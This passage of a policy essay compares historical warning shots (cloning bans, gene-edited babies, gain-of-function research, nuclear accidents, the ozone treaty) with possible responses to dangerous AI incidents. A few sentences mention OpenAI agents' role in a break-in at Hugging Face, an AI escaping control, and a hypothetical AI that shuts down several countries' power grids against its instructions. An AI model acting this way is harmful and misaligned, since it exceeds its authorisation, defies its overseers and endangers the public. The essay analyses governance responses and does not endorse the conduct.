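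At the end of 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the same sect, claimed to have produced the first cloned baby. It never offered proof, but the claim led several members of Congress to introduce new bills, according to *Cloning*, a history of the next Congress. On 27 February 2003 the House passed another wide ban by 241 to 155 and rejected a narrow one by 231 to 174, according to BioCentury's *House passes cloning ban* (2003). The wide ban won 61% of the votes cast, compared with 62% in 2001, so the supposed birth seems to have changed few minds. The Senate voted on neither version.

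### Why agreement was not enough

The two sides ranked the three possible outcomes in a way that favoured doing nothing:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of research cloning | Wide ban | No ban | Narrow ban |
| Supporters of research cloning | Narrow ban | No ban | Wide ban |

Each side could block the other's bill in the Senate, and each preferred no law to the other's. More evidence that someone might clone a baby did not help pass a law, because both sides already wanted to stop anyone from doing so. The evidence would have had to alarm one side enough that it gave up its position on research.

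Opponents of research cloning preferred no ban to a narrow ban on cloned babies, even though the narrow ban would have outlawed at least some of what they opposed. They argued that it would give research cloning official approval. It would also have made implanting a cloned embryo a crime, so in their view it would have required scientists to destroy every cloned embryo they made. They also had a tactical reason to oppose it, because their best chance of banning research cloning was to keep that ban in the same bill as the more popular ban on cloned babies.

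The House voted on a narrow ban again in June 2007, after Democrats had won control. The bill failed 204 to 213, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Dave Weldon, the Republican who had sponsored the wide bans, said that "half a loaf is worse" than none, according to UPI's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* (2007). The Bush White House also strongly opposed any bill that banned only reproductive cloning, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007).

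Britain's Parliament had already settled the question of research cloning, and in December 2001 it passed a ban on reproductive cloning alone, less than three weeks after a court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos. The American failure to pass a federal ban therefore had little to do with the difficulty of banning reproductive cloning. That failure may also have mattered little in practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cloning attempts, some states passed their own bans, and nobody is known to have cloned a person anywhere.

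American AI legislation has a similar problem. Many members of Congress want to require frontier developers to report dangerous incidents, but the FRONTIER Act combines that requirement with an override of state laws. Supporters of state laws may prefer no federal law to one with an override, and the companies' allies may prefer no federal law to one without it. If so, Congress may not pass a law even after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Trahan's proposal to override only weaker state laws is an attempt at a compromise that both groups would prefer to no law.

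### The United Nations declaration

The American dispute recurred at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to ban research cloning too, and in November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the discussion. A year later the committee decided to write a declaration instead of a treaty.

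The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) adds that 36 countries were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The declaration is not binding, and several countries that voted against it said it would not affect their policy.

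A United Nations press release summarises their reasons. Singapore's delegate said that every country still wanted to ban reproductive cloning but some had "hijacked" the effort. Britain blamed the failure to agree a treaty on countries that would not let others permit research cloning. Costa Rica blamed a small group that had rejected any reference to human life. Norway banned both reproductive and research cloning at home but voted against the declaration because it lacked general support.

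### Gene-edited babies in China

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass any changes on to their own children, and nobody knew whether the editing had also caused harmful mutations. The organisers of an international summit had agreed in 2015 that creating such children would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew it was safe, but this did not stop He.

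A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally, because China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no criminal law against it. The government then passed one, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo there can go to prison for up to seven years.

The births almost certainly caused this law. It came soon after them and closed the gap they had exposed. The scandal had also embarrassed the government, and no large Chinese industry stood to lose money from the ban. A comparable law on AI would cost a company that sells access to frontier models a lot of money.

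In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide pause on creating gene-edited children. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) asked governments to forbid the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed. The signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR, the editing tool that He Jiankui had used. The pause would not have covered laboratory research on embryos or treatments whose effects patients cannot pass on (Getz and Dellaire, 2019, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*).

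Lander and colleagues wanted each country to make a voluntary commitment, which did not require a treaty, and no worldwide treaty has followed. A 1997 convention bans heritable editing in about 30 European countries, but Britain, China and the United States never joined it.

### The American spending clause

The United States prevents gene-edited births through an unusual clause in the annual law that funds the FDA. Normally, a company can begin testing a new treatment on people 30 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money reviewing applications for edited embryos, but with that ban alone, a trial might have gone ahead by default. The clause therefore also provides that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", as quoted by ERLC (2023), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, so the 30 days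 never start and no trial can lawfully begin.

Congress first passed the clause in 2015, three years before He's announcement, so the births did not prompt it. That spring, Chinese scientists had reported the first attempts to edit human embryos in a laboratory, which may have influenced Congress. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Congress is going to renew its ban on creating CRISPR babies*.

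The clause nearly lapsed in 2019, six months after the births became public. A House subcommittee dropped it from that year's bill, and the full Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote on 4 June. Nita Lowey, the Democrat who chaired the committee, accepted the clause but objected that it was a blanket denial that ignored the merits of each case. Sanford Bishop, who had removed it, said colleagues had persuaded him that it was a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). Those committees have not replaced it with a permanent law. The House included the clause again in the funding bill it passed in June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026).

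The clause probably survives where the cloning bans failed because it affects only attempts to create a child, leaving the dispute over embryo research unsettled. A member of Congress who dislikes it would also have to hold up the FDA's entire budget to remove it. Legislators working on AI look for must-pass bills for the same reason. Because the clause has to be renewed every year, doubters can tell themselves that it is temporary, which makes it easier for them to accept.

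Congress has not adjusted the clause much to new evidence about benefits either. The clause also blocks a technique that combines genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease, a group of serious inherited disorders. Doctors in Britain, where the technique is legal, reported in 2025 that eight healthy babies had been born with its help. The House renewed the clause the next year without an exception for the technique.

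Private companies can still develop the technology that the clause keeps out of clinics. Cathy Tie, who runs the start-up Origin Genomics, showed NPR reporters a laboratory where her company keeps donated embryos to test its editing tools on cells taken from them (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). She hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to drop the clause. Others in the field fear that companies will move too fast, or that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. In the terms used for AI, the United States restricts the release of this technology but not its development.

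### Making bird flu more contagious

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, showed they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives a virus a new or stronger ability.

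The researchers said their results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone would copy the work. The US government had helped pay for both projects. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, but it changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year.

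The scientists stopped before any government required them to. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work, but it lasted a year. Like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it was voluntary, and the people who started it decided when to end it. They resumed in January 2013, saying they had explained the benefits of the work and governments had had time to review their rules.

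The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, stopping new funding for research that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more contagious or deadly in mammals. The White House cited recent accidents at federal laboratories. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers had also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on a government campus near Washington.

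None of these accidents involved an experiment to make a virus more dangerous, and none is known to have made anyone ill. But they undermined the assurance that top laboratories don't make such mistakes, and scientists who opposed the research were ready to use them. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events. The experiments themselves had shown the danger three years earlier, but the government had not stopped funding them in response.

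The pause affected 21 projects at first, but officials later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began sending the riskiest proposals to a review panel. The panel considered only a few projects in its first years and approved further work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

### After the pandemic

COVID-19 has killed millions of people since 2020, and its origin is still disputed. The virus first spread in Wuhan, a city with a leading laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses. Many virologists think it passed from animals to people at a market. American intelligence agencies are split, with the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA favouring a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. Even if there was an accident, gain-of-function research may not have been involved, since a laboratory can also leak a virus collected from the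 wild.

The United States tightened its rules slowly. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic viruses in China and other "countries of concern". Florida banned gain-of-function research on such viruses in 2023.

President Trump went further on 5 May 2025 with an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and suspended it elsewhere until the White House had written a stricter policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which the government has much less power to stop.

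That summer the National Institutes of Health told researchers to suspend work on dozens of projects. Some concerned tuberculosis, and scientists objected that these posed no pandemic risk. The White House was due to publish the new policy by early September 2025 but missed the deadline. One difficulty is defining the forbidden work, because virologists often change a virus's abilities in harmless experiments. A broad definition stops useful research, while a narrow one lets researchers argue that their project isn't covered. A ban on AI with "precursor characteristics", which Sanders and Casar propose, would raise the same problem.

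Trump blames a laboratory leak for the pandemic, so the pandemic probably contributed to his order. But he signed it more than five years after the outbreak began, and a president who found the market theory more convincing would have had less reason to sign it.

### If governments did not ban this, would they ban AI?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted some of his colleagues' hope that the world's governments would act together to stop anyone from building dangerous AI if an AI company demonstrated a frightening ability. He was pessimistic because the world had not even banned gain-of-function research.

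His argument is strong because banning such research looks much easier than restricting AI. Few laboratories do it, and they earn little money from it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that the research has had negligible benefits so far. They thought that if any event could lead to a ban on the riskiest work, COVID-19 would. In August 2025 they judged that the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the subject had become so politicised that a ban might be harder to get than before. Unlike COVID-19, a demonstration of dangerous AI capabilities would kill nobody, and restrictions on AI would threaten one of the richest industries in history.

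The most important objection is that the pandemic's origin is disputed, and governments can't tell from a disaster which activity to ban if nobody can establish what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even a small chance that research caused the pandemic should have been enough to justify a ban. A 1% chance that the research caused 10 million deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, far more than most banned products have caused. This is a good argument about what governments should have done, but it is weaker as a prediction of what they will do, because politicians find it easier to act against a proven cause than a possible one.

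AI developers may find it harder to deny responsibility. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack within two weeks, and nobody seriously disputes it. Congress had still enacted nothing by early December, but the attack did far less harm than a pandemic. A clear cause probably makes restriction more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Wentworth's premise also needs qualification. The US government stopped funding much of this research in 2014 and again in 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it seemed inclined to stop paying for the work. These measures were stronger than most government action on AI. But cutting funding restrains virologists because many of them depend on public grants. AI companies pay for their own research, so a government would need a law or some other power to compel them to achieve the same effect.

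Others replied to Wentworth that governments see the stakes of AI differently. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a costly and disruptive policy with no counterpart in virology. AI is also more familiar to the public than gain-of-function research, and it matters more to armies and economies. The pandemic may even have given states more power over their citizens, whereas an AI that escaped control would threaten the state itself. Governments are therefore more likely to react strongly to AI, but they could react by trying to build it faster. The chip controls are meant to slow a rival, and the United States has put no comparable limit on its own developers.

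The more likely a ban on virus research was in the first place, the more its absence should change expectations about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are responsive enough to ban dangerous AI together after a convincing demonstration. If responsive governments would have had a 90% chance of banning gain-of-function research after COVID-19, and unresponsive ones a 10% chance, the absence of a ban should lower that estimate to 10%. If responsive governments would have had only a 40% chance, because the virus's origin was disputed and the research was hard to define, and unresponsive ones still a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to 40%.

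The lower figure seems more accurate for national restrictions, since the United States did limit the research when accidents or a change of president made that possible. But Wentworth was asking about governments acting together, and no group of countries has agreed to limit gain-of-function research, even though no large industry depends on it and a virus that escaped from one country's laboratory could kill people in all of them.

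## Nuclear accidents and the ozone layer

Governments sometimes agree on binding international rules after a shock, and people who hope that a warning shot will lead to rules for AI often cite two cases. In September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents, but neither restricted reactors. In September 1987, about two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, although the negotiators did not know at the time what had caused the hole.

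### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people fled. Officials had given conflicting accounts, and a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, *The China Syndrome*, had opened 12 days earlier. After a presidential commission reported, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry founded its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other governments studied the accident, but it had harmed nobody abroad and they saw no need for a treaty.

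The Commission did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. In 1973 officials had expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* blames rules that tightened until new plants were uneconomical, and suggests that regulation could stall AI in the same way without a ban. However, utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, so the accident probably sped up an existing decline.

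The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Two international conventions followed. One requires countries to warn others promptly of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

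Governments could agree so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already included countries from both Cold War blocs. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point. The conventions also required very little of a country that had no accident. The Soviet Union kept running the other reactors at Chernobyl, and Ukraine closed the last of them only in December 2000.

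In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident got the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

| Accident | Harm | International response | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Very little radiation; about 140,000 people fled | No new agreement | American safety rules and industry inspections |
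| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within months; more than 300,000 people moved; fallout across Europe | After 5 months | Two binding conventions on warning and assistance |
| Fukushima, 2011 | More than 150,000 people moved; little radiation abroad | After 6 months | Non-binding action plan |

The strictest responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima came from individual countries. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, after a referendum. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest, although almost no radiation from the accident had reached Germany. France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors running.

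France and Germany saw the same accident, but Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a 2002 law to phase out its reactors, which Angela Merkel's government had weakened only months before Fukushima. This fits Birkland's view that a focusing event matters most where an organised group is ready to use it.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers put these cheap, non-toxic chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone in a chain reaction.

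The United States acted on this theory long before anyone had measured the damage. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, and the agency banned most CFC spray cans the next year. Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, stresses in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the law did not require conclusive proof. That is a much lower standard than the "empirical evidence" Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047. But spray cans were an easy place to start because they had cheap alternatives.

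The other uses were harder to replace, and formal talks on limiting them began in December 1986. The European Community resisted deep cuts, as did part of President Reagan's cabinet, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes an analysis from May 1987 that helped settle the dispute. In it, Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. The projections were uncertain and ran as far as 2165, but even if they overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the cut would still have been worth twice its cost. The council estimated that a further cut of 30% would save another 78,700 lives. Reagan approved both cuts in June, and about two dozen countries signed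 the treaty that September.

The treaty also dealt with countries that might stay out and profit from everyone else's restraint. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated these provisions for the United States, described the problem in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections. He explained that substitutes for CFCs cost more, so a refrigerator manufacturer outside the treaty could have undercut its rivals. The treaty therefore banned trade in the chemicals with such countries and provided for limits on products that contained them. According to Reinstein, members never had to impose the restrictions because every country eventually joined. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply.

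In the earlier example of two countries racing to build AI, a measure like this would reduce what a country gains by racing alone. The United States could offer to sell China advanced chips if it joined a treaty, but it already withholds many of them, so it has less left to withhold if China refuses.

### DuPont's change of position

In September 1986, before the formal talks began, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs announced that it now accepted international controls. One reason was probably the fear that the United States would act alone. The Domestic Policy Council warned Reagan in June 1987 that without a treaty, Congress and the courts might require cuts that put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. American companies such as DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, were also working on substitutes. Britain's ICI did not have them yet, so a treaty could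 help DuPont compete against it.

The substitutes were less ready than they might seem. Benedick says the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and the race for substitutes began after the signing. The companies knew of promising chemicals but had little reason to build factories for them until they could be sure CFCs would be phased out.

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. About three weeks later, after an international panel of scientists confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, the company said it would phase them out. The prospect of regulation had been enough for the industry to accept limits on CFCs, but DuPont agreed to stop making them only after scientists had confirmed the damage.

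### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Many accounts give the discovery of the ozone hole much of the credit for the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for instance, describes the treaty as "spurred on" by the discovery. British scientists reported in May 1985 that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring had fallen about 40% since the 1960s.

However, governments had already decided to seek a treaty. At a conference in Vienna in March 1985, they had passed a resolution to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding agreement in 1987 (*Ozone Diplomacy*, 2019). The hole did not settle the scientific argument either. Benedick told the Senate that during the talks most scientists considered it an anomaly, since it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Scientists did not establish that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after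 the signing.

A document from the time supports Benedick's view that he and his colleagues acted on foresight and not out of alarm, though he may also have liked to think so. The memo on which Reagan initialled his decisions in June 1987 discusses computer models, skin cancer, costs and the risk of American companies having to act alone, but does not mention the ozone hole.

Reinstein, by contrast, called the discovery one of the big events affecting the negotiations. A New Zealand newspaper report from August 1987, *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, also said that scientists' growing concern, particularly since the discovery, had hastened the treaty. Both accounts could be right, because an unexplained hole may have worried voters and made ministers keener to reach agreement even if diplomats left it out of their calculations. The hole probably made the treaty earlier or stronger,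 but it did not start the process, and there is no good way to tell how large its effect was.

The later proof had a much clearer effect. The 1987 treaty would have cut the use of the main CFCs by half. In June 1990, 53 countries agreed to ban them by 2000, "driven by disturbing new evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). The treaty already provided for regular scientific reviews, so governments could tighten its limits without negotiating a new agreement. If governments keep their current policies, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 (IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*).

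Waiting for visible damage would have been risky. Chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no apparent effect on ozone, and then ozone levels suddenly collapsed. Barnett and Thiergart have the same worry about relying on early signs in AI.

Unlike proof that an AI model is dangerous, proof that CFCs destroy ozone did not make anyone want more of them. The armed forces did want to keep some ozone-destroying chemicals, but for purposes unrelated to the damage, such as putting out fires in aircraft.

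### Five conditions for an agreement

Writers on AI governance have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to see when warning shots lead to international agreements. They propose that an agreement is more likely if:

- an existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty;
- people can tell clearly what caused the harm;
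- the harm crosses borders;
- governments' political interests are aligned enough for them to cooperate;
- a workable solution is already available.

The four cases were chosen because they were well documented, are often mentioned by people in AI governance, and differed in how much cooperation followed. Including failures was sensible, because a list of successes could not show which conditions made the difference. But five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of them. The conditions were also judged after the outcomes were known. This is a particular problem for political interests, because someone who knows that governments reached an agreement can easily conclude that their interests were aligned.

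A clear cause and an existing international agency don't fully explain when governments agree to treaties. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole, and in 2025 they adopted a binding pandemic agreement although they still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. The Fukushima accident had a clear cause and fell under the same international agency as Chernobyl, but it led to no new treaty.

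Choosing famous cases also leaves out disasters that people had no chance to respond to. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, an accident now rated one level below Chernobyl. The government kept it secret for decades, and no convention followed. A better test would take every accident above a certain severity and have people who don't know the outcomes judge whether the conditions held. The list is intended only as a rough guide.

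*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that governments respond best to a crisis when they can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It draws on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. This is some support for the first condition, though these cases too are few and well known.

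Even if all five conditions help governments reach an agreement, that agreement may not restrict anything. Chernobyl arguably met all five, but the conventions that followed did not require any reactor to shut down.

### A power failure across several countries

Wilkinson and colleagues list the failure of AI-controlled electricity grids among the crises that could push governments to cooperate. Suppose an AI system that helps run several countries' grids shuts them down, and engineers need a week to regain control.

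| Condition | Would it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Partly | National institutes could investigate, but AI has no equivalent of the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Uncertain | The cause could be the model, the operator's settings or an outside attacker |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Several countries would lose power |
| Aligned politics | For warnings, perhaps; for limits on development, no | The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel, but Trump opposes global rules |
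| Available solutions | For warnings, yes; for limits on development, only drafts | Governments could adapt the Chernobyl conventions |

In June 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such a body would fill the gap in the first row, but governments would have to give it that authority, and the blackout alone might not persuade them to.

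The most likely international result is an agreement, like the ones after Chernobyl, for countries to warn one another of dangerous AI failures and offer help. At home, governments might forbid grid operators to let AI control their equipment without a person's approval, which would restrict the use of AI but not its development. Limits on release or development would become more likely if investigators found that the model had acted against its instructions and that the same thing could happen outside power grids.

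Those who want stricter limits already have a full draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and the paper includes a plan for introducing the treaty in stages. But the system that caused the blackout might be far from superintelligent, and opponents could reasonably say that the treaty addressed a different danger. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in separate parts, with "red lines" that governments accept before a crisis. After a blackout, governments could apply a red line on losing control of essential services without agreeing on how close anyone was to superintelligence.
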